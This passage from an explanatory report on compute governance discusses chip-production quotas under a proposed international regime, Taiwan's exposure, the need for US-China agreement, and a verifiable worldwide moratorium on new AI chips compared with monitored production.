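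*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* does include state quotas, which governments could adjust for risk, demand, geopolitical stability and existing stockpiles. Recent output isn't one of these factors, but a state with a new fab could cite demand for its chips to request a quota that matched its production.

Taiwan would have the most to lose. It holds two-thirds of the quota in the invented case, but it might have no vote on the council. The draft's notes suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound and accept inspections without joining. It already does this for nuclear materials, through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that leaders in Taipei were uneasy about restricting the industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the world's fifth largest.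 A cap on production would go much further than those limits on sales to one country.

The United States and China would have to agree first. In September 2026 President Trump rejected an AI industry proposal to slow development of the most advanced models, saying America had to stay ahead of China. According to Hsiao, the executive who proposed it conceded that a limit both countries could verify might not be achievable.

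A complete halt would avoid the argument over shares. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, which rival states could check independently. They consider the technology for verifying that a fab has shut down more ready than the technology for checking that its output stays within a limit. A fab in a state outside the agreement would still be a problem. A halt would also deny everyone the benefits of new chips, so Scher and colleagues would let monitored production continue.
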